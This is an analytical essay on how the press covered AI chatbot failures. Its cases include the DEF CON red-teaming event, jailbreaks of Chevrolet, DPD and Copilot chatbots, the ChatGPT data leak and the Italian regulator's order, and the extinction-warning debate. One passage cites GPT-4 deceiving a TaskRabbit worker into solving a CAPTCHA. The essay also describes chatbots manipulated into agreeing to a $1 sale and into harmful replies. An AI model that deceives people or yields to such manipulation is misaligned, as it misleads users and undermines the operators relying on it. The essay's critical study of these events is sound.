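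The harms that reporters described were mostly bias and falsehood. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, began with a contestant who was elated to see blatant racism on her screen. *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue* listed political misinformation, defamatory claims and algorithmic discrimination among the categories. A man in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* wanted to know how students in Oklahoma could use the chatbots to navigate disputes over the teaching of history. Cybersecurity was also among the 21 topics, according to findings quoted by OODA Loop, but press coverage of AI safety in August 2023 was largely about near-term harm.

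DailyAI reported that Prabhakar said at the event, "everyone seems to be finding a way to break these systems". The organisers held back the results for months so that the companies could fix the problems, and the findings were less dramatic than that remark. ITPro Today reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into violating their own rules but easy to lead into error. The event was the largest public attempt to make chatbots misbehave, and its clearest evidence was about hallucination. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty mathematics, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation. These rates don't measure how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, because contestants chose what to submit and made only 2,702 submissions from more than 17,000 conversations.

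*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers shared their data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Officials had plainly adopted the idea that breaking chatbots could be a public service, though the count doesn't show that DEF CON was the reason the order included red-teaming. When the event returned in 2024, the organisers wanted major flaws in a model rather than "one-off jailbreaks", according to a participant writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

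### A one-dollar car and a rude poem

By the end of 2023, ordinary businesses had chatbots on their websites, and the public started testing those too. In December, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the site of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and got it to write computer code. His screenshots spread, and other people joined in. One of them, Chris Bakke, got the chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Tahoes started at $58,195, according to VentureBeat.

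Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) called it a prank when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1. It said the sale was not legally binding and repeated a Reddit user's prediction that the tech press would soon be tut-tutting about the dangers of AI. Landymore, in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*, did call it "an amusing but cautionary tale" and warned about chatbots leaking private data. Even the AI Incident Database's entry, *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1*, records that the chatbot "humorously agreed" to the sale, although the database has a policy against such human terms.

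Fullpath, the software company that had supplied the chatbot, told reporters that there had been more than 3,000 attempts to "hack" the chatbot and that it had "thwarted every attempt". The Autopian repeated the number in its headline, *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*. On the company's blog, its chief executive gave a different account in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023): hundreds of hacking attempts, all of which failed, and 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99% failed and about 30 succeeded. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused, which supported Horwitz's point that most attempts failed. But the word "hack" helped Fullpath by presenting it as the target of an attack rather than the seller of an unreliable product.

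In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot of DPD, a European parcel company, to find his parcel or pass him to a human. Instead, he got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update. The BBC's headline repeated this explanation, while the article described how Beauchamp had "convinced" the chatbot to criticise its owner. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* also blamed both the update and people who learned how to "abuse this particular error".

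Hardly anyone treated the customer as the injured party. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor of AI incidents, which carries AI-generated summaries of news events, identifies the harm as damage to the company's reputation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, compared the episode with Sydney and with a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard that preceded a $109 billion fall in its parent company's market value. A consumer reporter could have started with Beauchamp's report that he was no closer to finding his parcel, but the poem was more entertaining. In March 2026, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) still classed the episode as "embarrassment".

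### Copilot and the question of blame

The month after DPD blamed its own update, Microsoft blamed users for replies from its Copilot chatbot that had circulated in screenshots. In one, Copilot told someone who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die". Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had asked it whether he should end his life, and posted a reply that first encouraged him to keep living and then took that back.

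*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports Microsoft's statement that the prompts behind such replies were few and "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using the service "as intended" would not see anything similar. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

Some reporters checked the evidence. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* drew on the full conversation and acknowledged that Fraser seemed to be trying to confuse the chatbot at one point. But Copilot had behaved badly from the start, and the article concluded that it shouldn't produce such replies whether or not he was baiting it. A Digital Trends reporter assumed the PTSD screenshots were fake until he tried several versions of the prompt and got similarly unsettling answers.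 Daily Dot emphasized grandiose threats in which the chatbot claimed to command an army of drones, which made the same episode look more like Sydney's return.

Microsoft was explaining how the replies came about, while the reporters were asking who might read them, so both could be right. Nobody established that a vulnerable person had received these messages by accident. The user who claimed to have PTSD didn't respond to Davalos and Bass, and many of the later examples came from people repeating the experiment. That supports Microsoft's claim that the replies were rare, though the company gave no figure that would let anyone check it. Its defence still fails, because a company that offers a chatbot to everyone has to expect Fraser's opening question about suicide. A person in crisis might type that question, and is unlikely to be thinking about the service's intended use.

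The OECD monitor's entries show how unstable the classification was. On 26 February, the monitor listed the event as *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) and reported that someone had "maliciously manipulated" the system. Two days later, the entry was *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), which still blamed users' tricks but noted one user's denial. By 1 March, it was *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), which presented users as victims and reported harmful replies "even with standard interactions". All three entries also treat psychological harm as having occurred, on little more than the word of people posting screenshots.

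### From rude poems to weapons

*'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots*, in Science News Explores, says ChatGPT isn't supposed to help people "build bombs, hack bank accounts or tell racist jokes". One bypass might in principle defeat all three rules, which makes jailbreaks unusually easy to use on either side of the argument about AI risk. People concerned with present harms can object to the joke itself, while those concerned with catastrophe can treat it as an easy test of whether the rule against bombs would hold. Kevin Liu, who had exposed Bing's hidden instructions, made the second kind of argument to the *Post*, saying that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to a system that kept its hazardous capabilities.

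A chatbot's rude poem is weak evidence, however, that it would help someone build a weapon. DPD's chatbot broke a delivery company's rule about manners, and the maker of the underlying model can guard dangerous subjects much more heavily than rude ones. The record in Fullpath's logs also suggests that a chatbot can comply with one improper request and refuse many others. And forbidden advice is only dangerous if it is correct and hard to find elsewhere. The DEF CON contestants had the least trouble getting chatbots to give wrong answers, which is a reason to doubt chatbots' advice on weapons. The jailbreaks of 2023 were therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe was close. They were better evidence that the same failure would eventually be serious if filters stayed this easy to bypass while models became more capable.

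Reporters seldom mentioned weapons when they covered an actual chatbot incident. There seems to be no published count, but of nine articles on DAN, the Chevrolet and DPD chatbots and Copilot, from the *Post*, Business Insider (two), the Autopian, Futurism, the BBC, *Fortune*, Bloomberg and Gizmodo, only two mention weapons, both in passing. Near the end of its DAN article, the *Post* said that a different AI system, built to find medicines, could also be used to discover "lethal new bioweapons". The next sentence called the idea of a runaway AI destroying the world "far-fetched". In Bloomberg, Davalos and Bass quoted a security specialist who thought that a manipulated chatbot might produce instructions for a bomb. The nine articles were not chosen at random and are too few to support a percentage.

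Campaigners had reason to take more interest. The online newsroom of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, includes a *Post* story, *Chatbots are so gullible, they'll take directions from hackers* (Hunter, 2023). One link is little evidence of how often such groups used jailbreak stories.

### Anthropic's misuse filters

By November 2026, the conditional worry was affecting product launches. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and had supplied a model for DEF CON, paused the general release of its new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses and can catch requests that get past the chatbot's own training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces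 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The passage comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that developers' safeguards determine whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two months earlier, listed such misuse and loss of control among the serious risks of AI. Amodei is describing his own company's caution and has an interest in looking responsible, but postponing launches costs money, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than another warning would have been. The decision also answers part of the objection to the DAN-era argument, because Anthropic was judging its filters against what its newer models could do.

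News organisations again disagreed about what the main news was. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the pause in releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with a separate measure in the same essay, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. CyberScoop conflated the two and described the six weeks as a delay to a release. None of the three headlines mentioned misuse.

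## March and April 2023: the ChatGPT data leak and Italy's order

On 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Unlike jailbreakers, they had not tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop handling the data of people in Italy. The leak was clearly a privacy story, but the order was a more unusual one because the Garante also used privacy law against false statements and answers unsuitable for children.

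### An ordinary software fault

OpenAI's own account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the leak to the way ChatGPT's servers fetched information about users. The servers kept copies in a fast temporary store and reached it over a shared pool of connections, each with one queue for requests and another for answers. If a request was cancelled after it had gone in but before its answer came out, the next person's request could pick up that answer. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the right type and one user's details appeared on another's screen. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its servers that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests.

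The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were the subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and the card's type, expiry date and last four digits. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription management page. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else.

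Technology sites led with the exposure of credit card details, as in TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details with it*. PhoneArena's *OpenAI admits that a bug allowed ChatGPT to leak some users' credit card information* reported that 1.2% of those subscribers "had this payment information revealed", presenting an upper limit as the actual share.

OpenAI's post opened by blaming a bug in an open-source library, free software that outsiders maintain, and mentioned the company's own server change only in the technical section. The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), blamed the configuration of OpenAI's systems. Both accounts are defensible, since the flaw was in the library and OpenAI's change triggered it. The leak did not depend on a language model, and an online shop could have exposed its customers' details in the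 same way.

In early April, English-language outlets picked up Korean reports that employees in Samsung's semiconductor business had put company material into ChatGPT on three occasions. Two had pasted in source code to have it fixed or improved, and another had submitted a record of a meeting to get minutes. Users had caused this leak, not a software fault, so the obvious remedy was a workplace rule, and in May Samsung restricted its staff's use of such tools. OpenAI later told the Garante that, since ChatGPT's launch, a pop-up had warned users that its trainers might review conversations and told them not to share sensitive information. But OpenAI had also chosen to use those conversations to improve its models unless users opted out, and the Garante thought it had failed to explain this practice, among other things.

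### What prompted the order

The Garante's short order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), first states that the authority had taken note of "numerous media reports on the operation of the ChatGPT service". It does not mention the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, lists both media coverage and the leak as triggers. The Garante's later decision supports this account, because it traces the whole case to press reports about the bug.

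The press mattered here partly because OpenAI had not told the Garante about the leak. It had notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, within the 72-hour legal limit, and assumed that the authority would pass the information on. By OpenAI's count, 440 of the people potentially affected were in Italy.

The Garante named news coverage as its starting point, which is more direct evidence of agenda setting than a correlation between headlines and opinion polls. But the coverage explains only the timing of the order. None of the order's four complaints concerns the leak, and the Garante had already taken similar action against another chatbot in February.

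### Four complaints under one law

The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which governs the handling of information about identifiable people.

The Garante complained that OpenAI gave no information to users or to anyone else whose data it had collected. This was an exaggeration in the case of users, because OpenAI had a privacy policy. The Garante later criticised that policy at length for being available only in English, being hard to find before signing up, and not making clear that users' conversations helped to train the models. The policy contained nothing for people who had never used ChatGPT but appeared in its training text, so the complaint was accurate for them. OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 blog posts, research papers and notices since 2016, but these are little help to people who have no reason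 to look for them.

The GDPR also requires one of six legal bases for using personal data, which include consent, a contract and the company's "legitimate interest". The Garante initially found no appropriate basis for training the models. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, but its first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had applied only once Europeans discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. The Garante answered that this depended on the company's decision to offer the service. It eventually made the narrower finding that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before it started. The Garante left Ireland to decide the larger question of whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis.

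The Garante's complaint about accuracy treated hallucination as a privacy violation. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Garante wrote that ChatGPT's information "does not always correspond to the actual data". This reasoning covers a false statement about a living person but not a wrong drug dose or a wrong date for a battle. Some people objected that search engines return false information too. Bollettino ADAPT (2023) published the reply that a search engine's data can be isolated and then corrected or deleted, whereas ChatGPT supplies a finished product whose sources disappear in training. The distinction is sound, and OpenAI's own account supports it. The company told the Garante that it tried to correct errors with further training and, when that failed, stopped the person's information from appearing at all.

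The last complaint was about children. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not check their ages. The Garante wrote that younger children could therefore receive answers "totally unsuitable in relation to their level of development and self-awareness". This complaint is about content, and it fits a privacy law only because the GDPR has a special rule on children's consent and a general duty to build safeguards into a service. OpenAI objected that the consent rule applies only to companies that rely on consent, and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age checks. The Garante included the consent rule in its formal charges of January 2024, but for this complaint the later court judgment lists only violations of the general duties.

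The Garante can enforce only data protection law, so it had to describe a chatbot's faults as faults in the handling of data. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the European Commission had originally treated chatbots as low risk and that ChatGPT had since divided politicians over whether to regulate them more strictly. The newspaper observed that the order reminded the public that Europe already had a law regulating AI. Under data protection law, the Garante could demand a notice, a correction or a deletion, but it had no general power to require tests of a model's truthfulness before release.

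### Replika

On 2 February 2023, the Garante had issued a similar urgent order against Luka, the American developer of Replika, a companion chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. The authority cited press reports in that case too, along with tests of the app, and temporarily banned Luka from handling Italian users' data.

The Replika order put the danger to children and emotionally vulnerable people first, including sexual replies unsuitable for minors, and its points about notices and legal basis followed from that. The ChatGPT order put data first and children last. The same law could therefore support a child-protection case in February and mainly a data-collection case in March. Replika had not had a leak, so it is quite possible that the Garante would have acted against ChatGPT without one. In 2025 the Garante fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million.

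### The dispute over urgency

Much of the first Italian coverage came straight from the Garante's press statement of 31 March, which VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023) reprinted. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) and Blitz Quotidiano used identical wording to describe the leak of 20 March. Both presented the leak as background to the order, which never mentions it. Blitz Quotidiano also linked the order to experts' warnings about AI from the same days, including an open letter calling for a pause in development, although the order does not address the dangers of more powerful systems.

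The order restricted the handling of data and did not ban ChatGPT itself, but a chatbot can't answer people without handling what they type, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, had signed the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the authority's panel to meet. In a mailing-list message of 2 April, which Benedetto (2023) quoted in a reply, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency.

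Blengino was right about that. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it came to light. The panel held a video call with OpenAI's managers on 5 April, six days after the order, and ratified the order on 8 April. It is hard to see what harm would have come from waiting a week for the panel to meet first.

*ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante's statement of 12 April, comes closest to explaining why the order was urgent. It said the urgency would end once OpenAI had met the authority's demands on notices, people's rights and the legal basis for training. On this view the continuing violation was the emergency, which would make almost any violation by a popular service urgent. The timetable also weakens the case that the risk to children was urgent, because ChatGPT could return as soon as users had to declare their age, while a real age check could wait until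 30 September.

Other critics called the order excessive. According to Bollettino ADAPT, some thought the GDPR so poorly suited to AI that the Garante should have held back. The Garante argued in the order that the restriction had to cover everyone in Italy because there was no age check and because of the other violations. That argument doesn't explain why the Garante began with an immediate restriction rather than a deadline, which it set twelve days later.

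OpenAI later argued that it had received no complaints or requests from users about their rights in those months, so presumably nobody had been hurt. The Garante held that OpenAI's silence had made it impossible for people to exercise their rights. The Garante's argument is better, although it shows that OpenAI had denied people a right, not that anyone had suffered an injury.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

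The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, let users and non-users object to the use of their data, correct false personal data or delete it where correction was impossible, stop citing a contract as its legal basis for training on personal data, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

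OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form for Europeans who did not want their data used in training. The Garante had made hallucination a legal violation, but it let the service return without a fix. On false statements, OpenAI told the Garante only that it was continuing its research and that people could send requests by email or through a form.

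Although this was a privacy case, the age checks required Italian users to give another company more personal data than before. OpenAI hired Yoti, which let users submit a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti was to pass only a session number and the result to OpenAI.

The Garante wanted the information campaign to run on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, with content it had approved in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers without consulting the Garante, which expressed "strong opposition".

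The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that European regulators forced OpenAI to improve its practices and that OpenAI would have made none of the improvements voluntarily. That is too strong, because OpenAI already had an opt-out form for users in February 2023 and had drafted its assessment of legitimate interest by the end of that month. But the order did help people who did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that they had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened.

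### The fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the leak, identified a legal basis for training before starting it, informed people adequately, checked ages or run the 2023 campaign as instructed. Accuracy had been one of the charges, but the court did not include it when it later listed the violations. The Garante sent Ireland its files on violations it considered ongoing. These probably included hallucination, since ChatGPT was still making false statements about people.

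The Cross-Border Data Forum found the underlying violations hard to dispute but questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million the Garante had imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass facial recognition.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision. The court considered only which authority had the power to decide. Under the GDPR, a company based in the EU generally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main office. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

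The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion under which pending cases move to the new lead authority. The Garante read the opinion as limited to continuing violations, but it is worded as "mainly" concerning them, which the judge took to leave room for finished ones. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate.

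The judgment therefore does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law, or whether the 2023 order was urgent or proportionate. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the case to continue in Ireland. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If they are right, OpenAI may never pay a penalty for failing to report the leak, a violation that the Garante considered complete on 23 March 2023. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine against OpenAI* (2026) lists no appeal.

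## March to November 2023: extinction warnings and the charge of distraction

In the week that the Garante restricted ChatGPT over personal data, more than 1,800 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. By June, *TIME* had put the idea that AI could wipe out humanity on its cover, and critics were arguing that such warnings distracted people from harm that AI was already doing.

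### From the pause letter to the *TIME* cover

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer technology away from large-scale risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. It made much of its case through questions. Two were about propaganda and lost jobs, and the others were about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilisation. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

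Business Insider reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, thought the letter did not go far enough and did not sign it. On 29 March *TIME* published his alternative, an end to all large training runs everywhere. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes his demand that governments "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A commenter on a forum copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing.

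In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom reporters call the "godfather of AI", left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

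On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, they said openly that they wanted to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can respectably hold.

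*TIME*'s issue of 12 June had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on the cover. *MIT Technology Review*, in a summary reprinted by OODA Loop, said that public discussion had moved in six months from chatbots that wrote funny sea shanties to AI systems that could cause human extinction.

### Reporting on predictions

Reporters relied heavily on the standing of the people who predicted human extinction, because nobody could check such a prediction the way a reporter can check how many people a data leak affected and which company was responsible. Kahn (2023) opened *Fortune*'s first-day report on the pause letter with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of them an AI researcher. The *New York Times* headline on the extinction statement ended "Industry Leaders Warn".

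The signatures made the letter news, and they were also the part of it that reporters could prove false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a *Vice* report that the fake signatures included those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and China's president, Xi Jinping. Follow-up stories mostly set one expert's opinion against another's. Coverage of Sydney had also quoted experts who disagreed, but readers could compare their opinions with the transcript.

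Judging warnings by the speaker's standing favours people who already have it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said she had been forced out of Google after organising against a military contract. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that the people who raised concrete concerns earliest had generally been women, particularly women of colour, and that reporters treated Hinton differently: "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

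The tone of the coverage also became more serious. Reporters had been half-amused in much of their Sydney coverage, and would later treat DPD's swearing chatbot as a joke, but they reported a distinguished scientist's warning about extinction solemnly. Opponents tried to undermine that solemnity by calling the warnings science fiction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of "sci-fi" that was "dressed up as science" and pointed out that many experts had been describing AI's present risks for years.

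Chatbot mishaps played little part in the formal case for a pause. In the footnotes to its open letter, the Future of Life Institute cited books, research papers and press interviews in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledged risks. It did not mention Sydney, which had been front-page news five weeks earlier. On 31 March, however, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) did cite incidents, in an answer to readers who thought human-level AI was hype. One was a suicide, reported in the news, that followed conversations with a "GPT clone". Another came from OpenAI's account of its own testing, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The institute was using the suicide, a near-term harm, to persuade people who did not accept its larger claim.

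Some individual supporters cited mishaps more directly. Connor Leahy, who signed the letter, had called Sydney a warning shot, and Stuart Russell, who advised on the draft, later cited Kevin Roose's conversation in the Senate. In Techdirt's *2023*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls Roose's column a turning point after which alarming coverage grew rapidly. The order of events fits her account, but the letter's footnotes don't support it. The release of GPT-4 on 14 March explains the timing at least as well, since the letter defines the pause by reference to that model.

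### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

The distraction hypothesis has four premises, though few of its supporters state them all. People and institutions have limited attention. Stories about extinction draw attention away from near-term harm. Governments act on the problems that get attention. AI companies gain from the shift, which gives them a reason to encourage it.

The complaint began with researchers whom the pause letter had cited. The letter's first reference was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their joint reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering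 and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention tends to concentrate on one subject. If extinction became a global priority, they argued, issues such as workers' rights, privacy and cybersecurity would lose attention and resources, as would matters outside AI, such as climate change.

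Bunching makes a trade-off plausible, but limited attention does not by itself show that extinction and near-term harm compete for it. People might read about extinction instead of tax policy or football, and a frightening story about AI could make them more curious about its other faults. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that talk of a rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers to AI safety. Whether the two topics compete is an empirical question, but in 2023 those who said they did offered no measurements. Researchers later tested the claim in experiments.

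Critics were more specific about policy. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said in June that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Richards and colleagues argued that rules could conflict. For example, a government afraid of an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models, which could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate laboratories' reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They wanted policymakers to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. They also claimed that language models could not reason at all. Later models have made that claim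 very hard to defend, but the harms on their list do not depend on it.

Whittaker did most to develop the argument about corporate interests. In an interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which Malay Mail (2023) carried, she said that the technology industry risked having too much influence over its own regulation, and preferred to rely on privacy law and organised labour. In springerin (2024) she called stories of superintelligence "effectively advertisements" for technology that only a handful of companies had. The editors of *Nature* made a similar case in June 2023, using their headline to urge people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

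Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an AI enthusiast who opposed most restrictions on the technology, also suspected that companies would benefit. He expected them to get regulation that created a government-approved cartel and shut out start-ups and open-source competitors, while *Nature*'s editors expected less regulation. Companies might want either outcome, or each at different times, but an argument that treats both as proof of the same motive is hard to test.

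The industry was also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay on finite attention, is a vice-president at Google. In November, the month of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculation might crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta gave its models away for others to run and stood to lose from limits on open release. The pause proposed in the March letter would have interrupted the leading laboratories' main work, so the letter would have been an odd way to promote them.

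The May statement is more vulnerable to the charge, because the executives who signed it committed themselves to nothing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) compares them to people who want both to profit from bringing fire and to be trusted as the firefighters. It argues that if they really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. The Future of Life Institute had already explained this kind of inconsistency by suggesting that companies might want a pause but keep going because their competitors would. That is plausible, and it is a reason to want a rule that binds all the companies, but the statement did not ask for one.

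### Replies to the charge

The usual reply was that people can care about both kinds of risk. The Future of Life Institute called them "not mutually exclusive", and its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that both deserved to be taken seriously. Whittaker was complaining about what people actually did, so saying that they could or should care about both does not by itself answer the complaint.

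A better version of this argument is that some remedies serve both causes. The pause letter called for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes and an auditing system, all of which would help someone defamed by a chatbot. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent an extinction threat. The institute has since acted on this view. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies, aimed at companion apps, to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI.

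Supporters of the warnings also argued that present failures are evidence about future ones. If a company cannot stop its chatbot threatening a student, it has not shown that it could control something far more capable. The technology reporter Karen Hao said more generally in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the long-term worries "are actually based on real short-term worries". This argument supports studying the failures closely, but Richards and colleagues can accept it, since they favoured research on manipulative behaviour in AI systems and thought nobody needed "the specter of human extinction" to justify it.

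Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding about consciousness. Whittaker told Fast Company that there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people fell into a kind of trance when a machine seemed to listen to them. This was a good criticism of the coverage of LaMDA and Sydney, but it does not answer Tegmark's argument, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, that a competent superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably destroy humanity even if it was neither evil nor conscious. A year of stories about chatbots with feelings had made it easy to confuse the claim that AI was conscious with the claim that it was dangerous.

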